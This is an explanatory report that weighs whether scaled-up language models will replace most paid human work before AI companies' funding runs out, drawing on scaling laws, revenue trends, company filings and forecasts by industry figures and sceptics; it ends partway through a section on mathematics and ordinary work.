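# Will scaled-up language models replace most human labour before the AI industry's funding runs out?

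## The question, its conditions and the terms it uses

Large language models (LLMs), which underlie products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that first learn to predict text and then, through further training, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers have improved LLMs largely by using more computing power, and AI companies have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for the chips and data centres needed to expand further. Much of that spending is based on the expectation that larger models will do a great deal of the work people are now paid to do. Whether they can do most of it before the money for expansion runs out is both a technical and a financial question.

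The question links replacing labour to funding because wages are the largest sum that AI companies could hope to take a share of. In August, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’ is worth…*, described a reported plan by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, exceeds $30 trillion. Anthropic reportedly reached this figure by counting all the work that AI models could complete. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion at the end of July 2026, about 0.2% of that market. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd and noted that the annual output of the United States is $32.5 trillion. Alex Brunicki, a venture investor, told Nolan that professionals would treat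 the number as a mission statement and look harder at nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported aim of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. A company could reach that target while replacing only a small fraction of human work, so AI could keep its funding without replacing most labour.

### Three conditions

The answer is yes only if models keep improving as developers apply more computing power, the improvements let AI replace workers rather than merely help them, and both happen before funding shrinks. Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

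AI progress can stall even when investors are willing and the products are useful. In an essay recorded in January 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI, observed that much of the progress of the previous two years came from giving models time to reason before they answered. Going from no reasoning time to a minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to spend ten minutes, or a hundred, on ordinary questions. Unless developers found another way to use computing power to make models more capable, further spending would bring little improvement.

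Models can also improve quickly at tasks that make up only part of a job. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, gives the example of software engineers who spend half their time writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a 100-hour project still takes 55 hours, because a person still has to decide what to build and agree it with colleagues. Each engineer's output slightly less than doubles.

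An AI company could also go bankrupt because of timing alone, even if its models by then do everything their makers had hoped. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, the podcaster Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the company did not buy more computing power if it expected such capable AI so soon. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order capacity based on a guess about later revenue. He said that if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

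The three conditions depend on each other. Investors pay for the next round of training because the last one produced better models and more sales, so funding would tend to last longer the more the models improve. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the three will therefore tend to understate the chance that all of them hold.

### How developers train and run a model

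Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network receives text with a piece missing and predicts the piece. The training program compares the prediction with the original and adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make later predictions more accurate. This repeats over trillions of pieces of data. Scaling pretraining means using more parameters and more data, and so more computing power. Scaling laws are measured relationships between these quantities and a model's prediction error. Under these laws, error falls steadily with scale, but each equal reduction requires multiplying the computing power again. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year.

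In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Early versions relied on human raters choosing the more helpful answer. Since 2024 developers have put far more effort into problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, for which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning. Scaling this stage means more attempts at more kinds of task. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same pattern here as in pretraining, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time across many kinds of task. But reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, as 80,000 Hours notes, so its compute can now grow only about as fast as the total.

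Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. Developers scale it by letting a model reason for longer about one problem, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the most common answer. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o1 became steadily more accurate on coding problems as its thinking time rose a hundredfold. A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference with every use, so an ability that depends on very long reasoning can cost more than the worker it would replace. Inference costs also fall quickly. OpenAI first passed one difficult reasoning test in late 2024 by spending $4,500 per question on computing. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI matched the result a year later for $11 per question.

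Attempts to automate whole pieces of work mostly use agents. An agent is a model running in a loop with a memory and access to tools. It makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and revises the plan until it reaches the goal or stops.

### What counts as "most human labour"

"Most human labour" can mean more than half of the tasks people do, more than half of their jobs, or more than half of the wage bill, which is the total paid to workers. These shares can differ. Suppose ten people each do ten tasks of equal length, and AI takes over six tasks in every job. It has replaced 60% of the tasks but none of the jobs yet. The employer might keep all ten people and produce more, or combine the remaining forty tasks into four jobs and dismiss six people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a paper on the economics of automation, treats exposure to AI, adoption, the reassignment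 of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. The effect on pay can't be worked out from task counts either. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which drew on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, notes that automating part of a job may raise or lower the wage, depending on how much expertise that part required.

The wage bill is the easiest of the three to compare with revenue and investment, because it is also a sum of money. Unless a passage says otherwise, "most human labour" below means work, including physical work, that earns more than half of all wages, valued at the wages of late 2026. The date matters because AI will lower the price of the work it does. According to 80,000 Hours, AI might bring in $10 trillion or less even while replacing labour that had cost $25 trillion. The world's white-collar workers earn roughly $25 trillion a year, and Patel put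 all wages at upwards of $50 trillion, so replacing office work alone would barely reach the threshold. Crossing it would not necessarily cause mass unemployment, since new kinds of work may appear as old ones disappear.

Work is technically replaceable when AI could do it to the required standard for no more than a human costs, even if no employer has switched. It is actually replaced only when it has moved from paid people to AI. In this report, "replace" means actual replacement unless stated otherwise, because an employer who has not switched pays AI companies nothing for the work.

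Forecasts often concern when machines could replace workers, and small changes in wording shift the answers considerably. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when all occupations would be fully automatable. Their estimates for the second question were much later, with a 50% chance only after 122 years, although a machine able to do every task could presumably do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defined full automation of labour with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded roles such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Its dates are therefore not direct estimates of when employers will have replaced people with machines.

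The gap between possible and actual use can be wide. In March 2026 Anthropic compared the tasks that an LLM could in theory make at least twice as fast with the tasks people were using Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% and the share in actual use was 33%. The 33% covers only one company's product, the theoretical ratings date from early 2023, and doubling a worker's speed falls well short of replacing the worker. Anthropic's explanations for the gap include the models' limits, legal constraints, and the need for particular software and for a person to check the result. Cost can also limit use. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work that AI could technically take over, but where developing the model and paying people to oversee it would make full automation uneconomic. Such work is not yet technically replaceable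 by the definition above.

Amodei and Patel disagree about why adoption is slow. Amodei attributes much of the slowness to diffusion, meaning the time that legal review, security approval and reorganisation take inside a large firm. He told Patel that trillions in revenue might arrive one year, two years or conceivably five years after the technology. Patel suspects that people often use "diffusion" to excuse what the models cannot do. He argues that an AI able to do a job should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has proved itself. He thinks the main thing missing is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job after training has ended. If Amodei is right, funding has to cover a delay between technical replaceability and actual replacement, but if Patel is right, much of the work is not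 yet technically replaceable and reorganising firms will not change that.

### Funding runway

A company's funding runway is how long it can keep spending as planned before it must earn more, raise more or cut back. The simplest estimate divides its cash by its cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in. A company with $30 billion that burns $2 billion a month has fifteen months. This estimate is misleading when a company has promised to spend much more later, especially under take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing as showing about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. With no cash burn, Anthropic would have an unlimited runway by the simple estimate. But it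 also had roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing, six times its cash, and can meet them only if revenue keeps growing or investors put in more.

The industry's runway is how long AI developers, the cloud companies that build data centres, and their lenders and shareholders can together keep expanding as planned. It can be longer than any single developer's runway. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay from about the end of 2025, argued that Google could survive a crash in reasonable shape, then hire the researchers and take over the half-built data centres of companies that had not. The same commenter guessed that a crash might leave the largest training runs of 2031 with a third of the computing power they would otherwise have had, which would slow scaling without ending it. The industry's runway can also be shorter than a single developer's,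 because a developer with plenty of cash still depends on suppliers who borrow to build, and it cannot expand on schedule if those suppliers' lenders withdraw.

### How the question arose

Researchers had published scaling laws for language models by 2020, and larger models continued to follow them for several years. In 2024 many observers thought the gains were fading. Reasoning models then arrived, and by early 2025 the heads of the leading companies were predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about two to five years. AGI means, roughly, a system better than people at almost all cognitive tasks.

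The argument that AI would either transform the economy by about 2030 or slow down took shape in that period. As 80,000 Hours sets it out, the computing power available for AI has been growing about threefold a year, partly because AI has taken chips away from other uses. AI chips already fill around half of the most advanced production capacity, so that share can double at most once more, after which growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can build new factories. Electricity and researchers will become scarce at around the same time. 80,000 Hours therefore expects that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will earn enough and help enough with its own research to overcome these limits, or progress will slow. It estimated in January 2026 that by 2032 the next model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, which investors would hesitate to pay unless they were already convinced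 that AI would replace human labour on a massive scale.

During 2025 it became clear that training on mathematics and code had not made models equally good at messier work, such as organising an event, and the AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. By February 2026 expected dates had moved earlier again, after new coding agents proved useful to many programmers. 80,000 Hours thought both shifts were probably too large.

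A separate debate asked whether AI was a financial bubble. Nolan recalls that in October 1999, 199 internet companies had a combined market value of $450 billion on $21 billion of sales. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* says AI is a bubble if AI companies cannot earn enough from the technology to justify the investment. By this definition, AI could be a bubble and still transform the economy, because cheap open models could hold down the leading companies' prices. The essay also claims that if LLMs were a quick path to AGI, there would certainly be no bubble. That does not follow from its own definition. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, or the revenue could arrive a year too late for companies that had borrowed against it, as in Amodei's example. Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. It cited the companies' failure to make profits, but Anthropic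 took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and 80,000 Hours put the leading AI developers' annualised revenue at around $100 billion that autumn. Customers are clearly willing to pay for the models, though this revenue is still small compared with the commitments it has to support.

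## The case that scaling will reach most work in time

People who expect scaling to succeed in time argue that capability and revenue rise together, so the industry's spending commitments look too large only when compared with today's sales. Benjamin Todd argues in an 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030 that several ways of improving models will keep working until at least 2028, that researchers will find others, and that each generation of models will earn enough to pay for the next. "Simply extrapolating existing trends 1–5 years ahead could get us there," he writes.

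Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He measured how fast computing power and algorithms had improved, compared this with how much better the models had become, and projected both forward to AGI within the decade. Todd, whose own reasoning is similar, calls the first chapter perhaps the most compelling argument for near-term progress. Todd multiplies the growth in computing power by the gains from better algorithms to get "effective" compute, which has been rising about twelvefold a year. On that trend, by about 2028 developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The same increase separated GPT-4, which outscored most high-school students on college entrance exams, from GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

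### Several drivers of progress

Todd names four drivers (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents) and argues that each has room to grow until at least 2028. For pretraining, he cites Amodei's estimate that training a model of the size expected in 2028 would cost about $10 billion. Google, Microsoft and Meta could each afford that, since each makes $50–100 billion a year in profit. Pretraining has grown more slowly recently, which Todd attributes to developers finding better uses for their chips.

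Reinforcement learning can supply its own training data. A model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, and the developer keeps the attempts that reached the right answer. The next model trains on those attempts and can then solve harder problems. Progress in mathematics has been faster than Todd himself expected. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had nearly solved it by September 2026.

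Longer reasoning can also be used in training. Developers let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give nearly the same answers immediately, and then repeat the process. For agents, small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 82% of the time. Todd thinks this is one reason AI often seems useless at a kind of task until it suddenly becomes good at it.

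Todd also expects new drivers of progress, since one has appeared every year or two. Coding agents followed reasoning models, and developers have since trained agents to work in large teams. He attributes this pattern to researchers noticing when a method is running out and looking for another, and he expects them to find at least one more by 2030. Many are now working on continual learning and learning from small amounts of data. Models are weak at both, which holds them back in long projects.

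This is a short record to generalise from. The drivers of progress all use more computing power, and so does the search for new ones. If one method runs out, progress can continue through the others, but a shortage of money would slow them all at once.

### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Revenue therefore has to grow fast enough to pay for the computing. In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. The company still loses money that year because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. It can keep doing this only while each new model earns far more than the last.

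So far, revenue has grown that fast. Todd puts the leading developers' annualised revenue at about $100 billion in autumn 2026, after growing more than threefold a year for over four years. Reaching $10 trillion would take another hundredfold increase. At threefold a year, that would take about 4.2 years, until around the end of 2030. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue grew at a rate of about 5.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $10 trillion in about 2.7 years, in the middle of 2029.

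*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a more ordinary slowdown, in which growth would fall from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% typical of mature technology companies. The table compares the three paths, with one year for each step of the slowdown and 25% growth in the last.

| Autumn | Threefold a year | 5.5-fold a year | Slowing growth |
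|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 2027 | $0.3 trillion | $0.55 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $0.9 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.7 trillion | $16.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $8.1 trillion | | $1.1 trillion |

If growth then stayed at 25%, revenue would not reach $10 trillion until about 2040.

Growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger. *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, identified seven American companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and the median company grew about 30% a year. Epoch AI found no company that had tripled its revenue in a year starting from $10 billion or more. AI companies have since broken this pattern. You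 and Bye report that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $105 billion by August 2026. The older cases are therefore a poor guide to the next year or two, but the growth has to end at some point. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. For Todd's projection to hold, the trend would have to last for about four of those years.

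Revenue growth already shows some signs of slowing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose only from about $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October (the later figure is from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). At that pace, revenue grows about 2.4-fold a year, and if the whole industry kept to it, industry revenue would reach $10 trillion in about 2032. Three months is too short a period to establish a trend, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about 14% in October alone. Even so, Anthropic has warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply, and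 Pritchard (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat at $50 billion in November.

Even threefold revenue growth would leave little money to spare. Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this roughly triples each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion. On the threefold path, the leading developers would have revenue of $2.7 trillion by that autumn, and other companies' AI sales would help cover the difference. On the slowing path, their revenue would be $0.9 trillion, and the industry would have had to cut its building plans long before.

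### What $10 trillion would mean

Todd thinks AI systems that earned $10 trillion a year would probably be close to AGI, by which he means AI that can do most remote work. He calls this an order-of-magnitude guess. $1 trillion seems too low for such a system, and $100 trillion would be nearly all of world output. White-collar wages are about a quarter of world output, while $10 trillion is a little under a tenth. But employers take time to adopt new technology, so Todd expects that a system earning $10 trillion for the first time would earn several times more once fully in use.

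A rough calculation by Epoch AI lends this some support. Epoch assumed that work that can be done remotely accounts for about 20% of world output, or $22 trillion, that AI makes this work 10% more productive, and that OpenAI captures a tenth of the gain. OpenAI would then earn about $220 billion. To earn $10 trillion from remote work, AI companies would have to add $20 trillion of value, even if they captured half of it. That would nearly double what remote workers produce, which tools that make office workers slightly faster could not do.

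But revenue on that scale would be stronger evidence that AI is capable than that it has replaced workers. Remote workers could use AI to produce twice as much and keep their jobs, and AI companies could also earn money from advertising, shopping or new medicines. The revenue trend also isn't independent evidence that capable AI is coming. Todd accepts that revenue growth will slow if capabilities stop improving, so extending the trend to $10 trillion assumes that capabilities will keep improving.

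Office work accounts for barely half of all wages, so replacing most human labour also requires robots. Todd hopes that if AI can do AI research, it will bring breakthroughs in robotics. Amodei told Patel to "tack on another year or two" for robots.

### What the company heads expect

The heads of the three leading AI companies expect AGI sooner than Todd does. 80,000 Hours quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI," and in July 2026, "We are, like, in the singularity now." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as ten years away. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away, and in June 2026 he said, "We're only a few years out now."

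Amodei has given the most detailed forecast. He expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning models that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as a remote worker does. He told Patel in February 2026 that he was 90% confident of this within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. His remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He found it hard to imagine AI companies not earning trillions of dollars by 2030.

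These executives see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also use their forecasts to raise money. A forecast can also come true without the expected effect on work. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within about three years it would be hard to tell a model from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had happened, but said he had expected such a model to automate large parts of white-collar work, which it had not.

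### Todd's odds and the objections he takes most seriously

Todd describes three scenarios for AI progress, given the limits he expects it to meet between 2028 and 2032 and assuming no major pause in development. He gives a 40% chance to the fast scenario, in which AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years. He gives 30% to the medium one, in which progress starts to slow around 2029 but AI still becomes transformative before 2036. The remaining 30% covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI masters clearly defined tasks but not open-ended work, and the world looks fairly normal for decades. He says each number could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

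These odds are for what AI will be able to do, so the chance of actual replacement by the same dates must be lower.

Todd thinks the strongest objection is that many important tasks are too messy for reinforcement learning, which needs answers that a computer can check quickly. These tasks are poorly defined, take months or depend on detailed knowledge of one organisation. If most office jobs consist largely of such tasks, AI will remain a tool and people will remain the bottleneck. In Todd's account, once AI had automated the checkable tasks, revenue would stop growing, free models would catch up and reduce profits, and investors would become reluctant to pay for more research.

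He replies that models are improving at messy work about as fast as at tidy work, from a lower starting point. He cites the hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin, who in January 2026 dismissed most of an AI's output as "garbage". By May, Griffin was saying that agents took hours or days to do work that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. Griffin's account is more persuasive than a developer's claim because he buys AI rather than selling it, but it is one man's account of one firm. Todd's colleague Wiblin reviewed the evidence of 2026 and found it less decisive than it first looks, and he counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

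### Buying computing power too early or too late

Although Amodei is confident in the technology, he has bought less computing power than he could. When he spoke to Patel, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion annualised. Two more years at that rate would have taken it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To buy enough computing power for that, Anthropic would have had to place the $1 trillion-a-year order that he said could bankrupt it, or about $5 trillion over five years. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. Amodei therefore bought enough for strong growth but not for two more years of tenfold growth, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

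Patel replied that such caution seemed to fit someone who thought transformative AI was ten years away. Amodei said the risk of even a small timing error justified it, since a company that bought computing power for mid-2027 would fail if the technology came in mid-2028. He also thought buying more would bring limited gains, since each extra dollar spent on training achieves less than the one before.

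Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, close to the rate Amodei had declined to bet on. The company had to rent extra computing capacity on short contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Nolan reports that this was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. Losing a few points of margin by buying too little was still much less serious than the risk of buying far too much, which could have destroyed the company. Anthropic has since committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time.

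## The case that language models stall before the money is recovered

Sceptics give three reasons for expecting AI companies not to earn back what they spend, and often treat them as one. LLMs may have a defect, such as failing on unfamiliar problems, that more computing power will not fix. Each improvement may cost more than investors will pay. Or the models may be good, but competition may stop their developers from making money. If competition were the only problem, AI could still take over most work even if its investors lost all their money.

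In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry's finances, discussed whether someone has to think the technology is bad to think AI is a bubble. He said that the finances override any hope for the technology. But he also claimed that the models had hit the limits of scaling and "aren't getting better".

### Do LLMs have a lasting defect?

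Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever likened models to the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate more and train on all of them.

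Sutskever thinks this may explain why models did so well on tests but had so little effect on the economy at the time. Developers have to choose the tasks they use in reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they take ideas from the tests they want a new model to do well on, in which case high scores would partly reflect preparation for those tests. His everyday example was a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the new bug by bringing back the old one.

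Sutskever still expects AI to have a very strong economic impact, but thinks researchers must first find better ways for models to learn. One possibility is a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether the attempt is going well. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. With a value function, it could learn much sooner that an approach was unpromising. He expects this to make training more efficient, but regards poor generalisation as the deeper problem.

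Bateman names the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among the more pessimistic critics, who consider LLMs a dead end on the way to AGI. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that scaling had made LLMs better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension.

Even if language models generalise badly, they could do a lot of paid work. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* says that models still fail on problems unlike their training data, and that developers partly hide this by training them on more kinds of problem. If developers can cover most of the tasks people are paid to do, the defect makes automation expensive but not impossible. It would firmly limit automation only in work where new kinds of problem keep turning up.

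### Are the returns too small to pay for?

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* shows how slowly prediction improves with computing power. It defines accuracy as one divided by the model's prediction error. In the scaling law it examines, accuracy rises as the 1/20th power of the computing power used in training:

accuracy ∝ (computing power)^(1/20)

Ten times the computing power therefore raises accuracy by about 12%, and doubling accuracy takes 2^20 times as much, or about a million times. But customers pay for usefulness, which can increase a lot even when prediction error falls slowly. By the same formula, the 300,000-fold increase in effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would not quite have doubled accuracy, yet GPT-4 could do far more.

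Hooker (2025) argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that scaling laws reliably forecast only pretraining error, not how well a model will do particular tasks. She also points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

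These comparisons show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to quality. But most of them are between newer small models and older large ones, so they don't show that a large model trained with the newer techniques would gain nothing from its size. Distillation also requires a large model for the small one to learn from. And Hooker expects some progress to come from inference compute, which requires a lot of chips.

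Sutskever makes the more limited claim that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but probably wouldn't transform everything. A commenter on the bubble essay projected that the models of 2029–2031 would use 100 to 400 times the computing power of the best models in use at the end of 2025. So a hundredfold increase is a large part of the expansion that AI companies want investors to fund. If Sutskever is right, investors will get better models, but replacing most labour will also depend on new methods that nobody can schedule.

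Zitron's version has held up much worse. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes his statement from summer 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". In November 2025 he told Bateman that models would always be pretty much like the ones people were seeing then. A year later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

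### Can the companies keep the value?

In *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) expects selling LLMs to be a "lousy" business, with high running costs and little to keep rivals out, but he thinks the spending will leave behind a lot of useful technology.

Marcus has warned about competition since August 2023. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) recalls predicting that OpenAI would lose its lead, because every company was using similar techniques and data, and that price wars would follow. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) says that Chinese models with freely downloadable weights have forced prices down. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

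In *Running Dry*, published on 3 November, Zitron (2026) argues that the boom will end when lenders and investors stop paying for it, and he sees signs that they are stopping. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. He calculates that $11 billion would pay for less than three months of OpenAI's computing. But he also reports that OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and has since received $35 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from SoftBank. The disappointing round suggests that investors have become more cautious, but not that OpenAI is about to run out of money.

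In 2025 he also predicted a "subprime AI crisis", in which AI companies would have to stop subsidising their customers and charge what their models cost to run, and customers' bills would soar. Zitron's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (2026) says that in early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began charging business customers by the amount of text processed, and that some customers used up a year's budget within months and then capped their spending. But the two companies' revenue kept growing quickly until at least August, so most customers evidently thought the models were worth paying for. Growth has slowed since then, which fits Zitron's account better.

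Zitron's claim in *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 1)* that neither company has a path to profitability is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Marcus acknowledges one profitable quarter at Anthropic but attributes it to unusually heavy use and to subsidies from Elon Musk. Zitron's record is also a reason for caution. Luu notes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

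### What a crash would show about the technology

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that if LLMs were a quick path to AGI, there would be no bubble. It concludes that if there is a bubble, LLMs are not a quick path, and probably not even an early step on a long one.

The starting assumption fails because the essay grants that a transformative technology can still be a bubble. The last step also fails, because the assumption is only about quick paths to AGI. Even if it were true, a crash would not rule out LLMs leading to AGI in fifteen years.

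A crash would still be some evidence that LLMs are not a quick path to AGI. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that they are, and you put the chance of a crash at 30% if they are and 80% if they aren't. A crash should then lower your 50% to about 27%. But if you thought a crash equally likely either way, say because competition would destroy profits in both cases, it should not change your estimate. So it matters why the crash happened. A crash that happened because models stopped improving and revenue collapsed would be much stronger evidence about LLMs than one that happened because a lender withdrew.

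The market fall of November 2026 was a poor test of the technology. *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (Betz, 2026) reported Huang's departure on 12 November. By 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 29% since the end of October, despite strong quarterly results (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*, 2026). On 16 November, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped, partly because Nvidia's interim chief was likely to invest less in the company's own customers. On 19 November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

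### The essay's signs after a year

The essay also lists signs that AGI from LLMs was not close. Its author thought the best models were improving only slowly, except at coding, but that is no longer true. Besides the Riemann proof, models have nearly solved FrontierMath.

The complaint that AI companies make no profits is now partly out of date because of Anthropic's results. The author also expected that a real path to AGI would bring efficiency gains large enough to reduce investment in computing. The gains came, but investment rose anyway because developers found more uses for the chips.

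Expert forecasts of AGI have swung both ways rather than moving steadily against LLMs, so they are weak evidence in either direction. *Is AI progress slowing down?* concluded that industry leaders' forecasts should not be trusted, because those leaders had reversed their views on scaling before.

It is harder to say whether there has been a surge in new software. Coding agents are now useful to many programmers, but people still have to review the code and fit it into larger systems. In the comments on the essay, one writer guessed that handing half of Google's coding to LLMs would raise the company's productivity by about 10%, with a possible range of −5% to 25%. The returns to business customers are also disputed. Marcus cites many studies that found none, but customers keep spending more. The stock market's signals are as mixed as when the essay appeared.

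Three of the signs clearly still hold. There is no mass unemployment. The US rate was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). There has been no sudden economic leap either. The economist Jason Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Models also still make things up or get them wrong, which matters most where nothing catches the errors.

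But these signs would persist for a while even if the sceptics were wrong. As one commenter pointed out, if LLMs became AGI in three to five years, most of the economic effects would appear only near the end of that period. The absence of mass unemployment in 2026 is therefore evidence that AGI has not arrived, but much weaker evidence that it won't arrive by 2030.

### Mathematics and ordinary work

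The sceptics' best current reply is that AI has succeeded mainly where a computer can check the answer. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives two reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. It also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 and led to little else.

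The point about human guidance is the weaker one. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received most of its problems in a single prompt.

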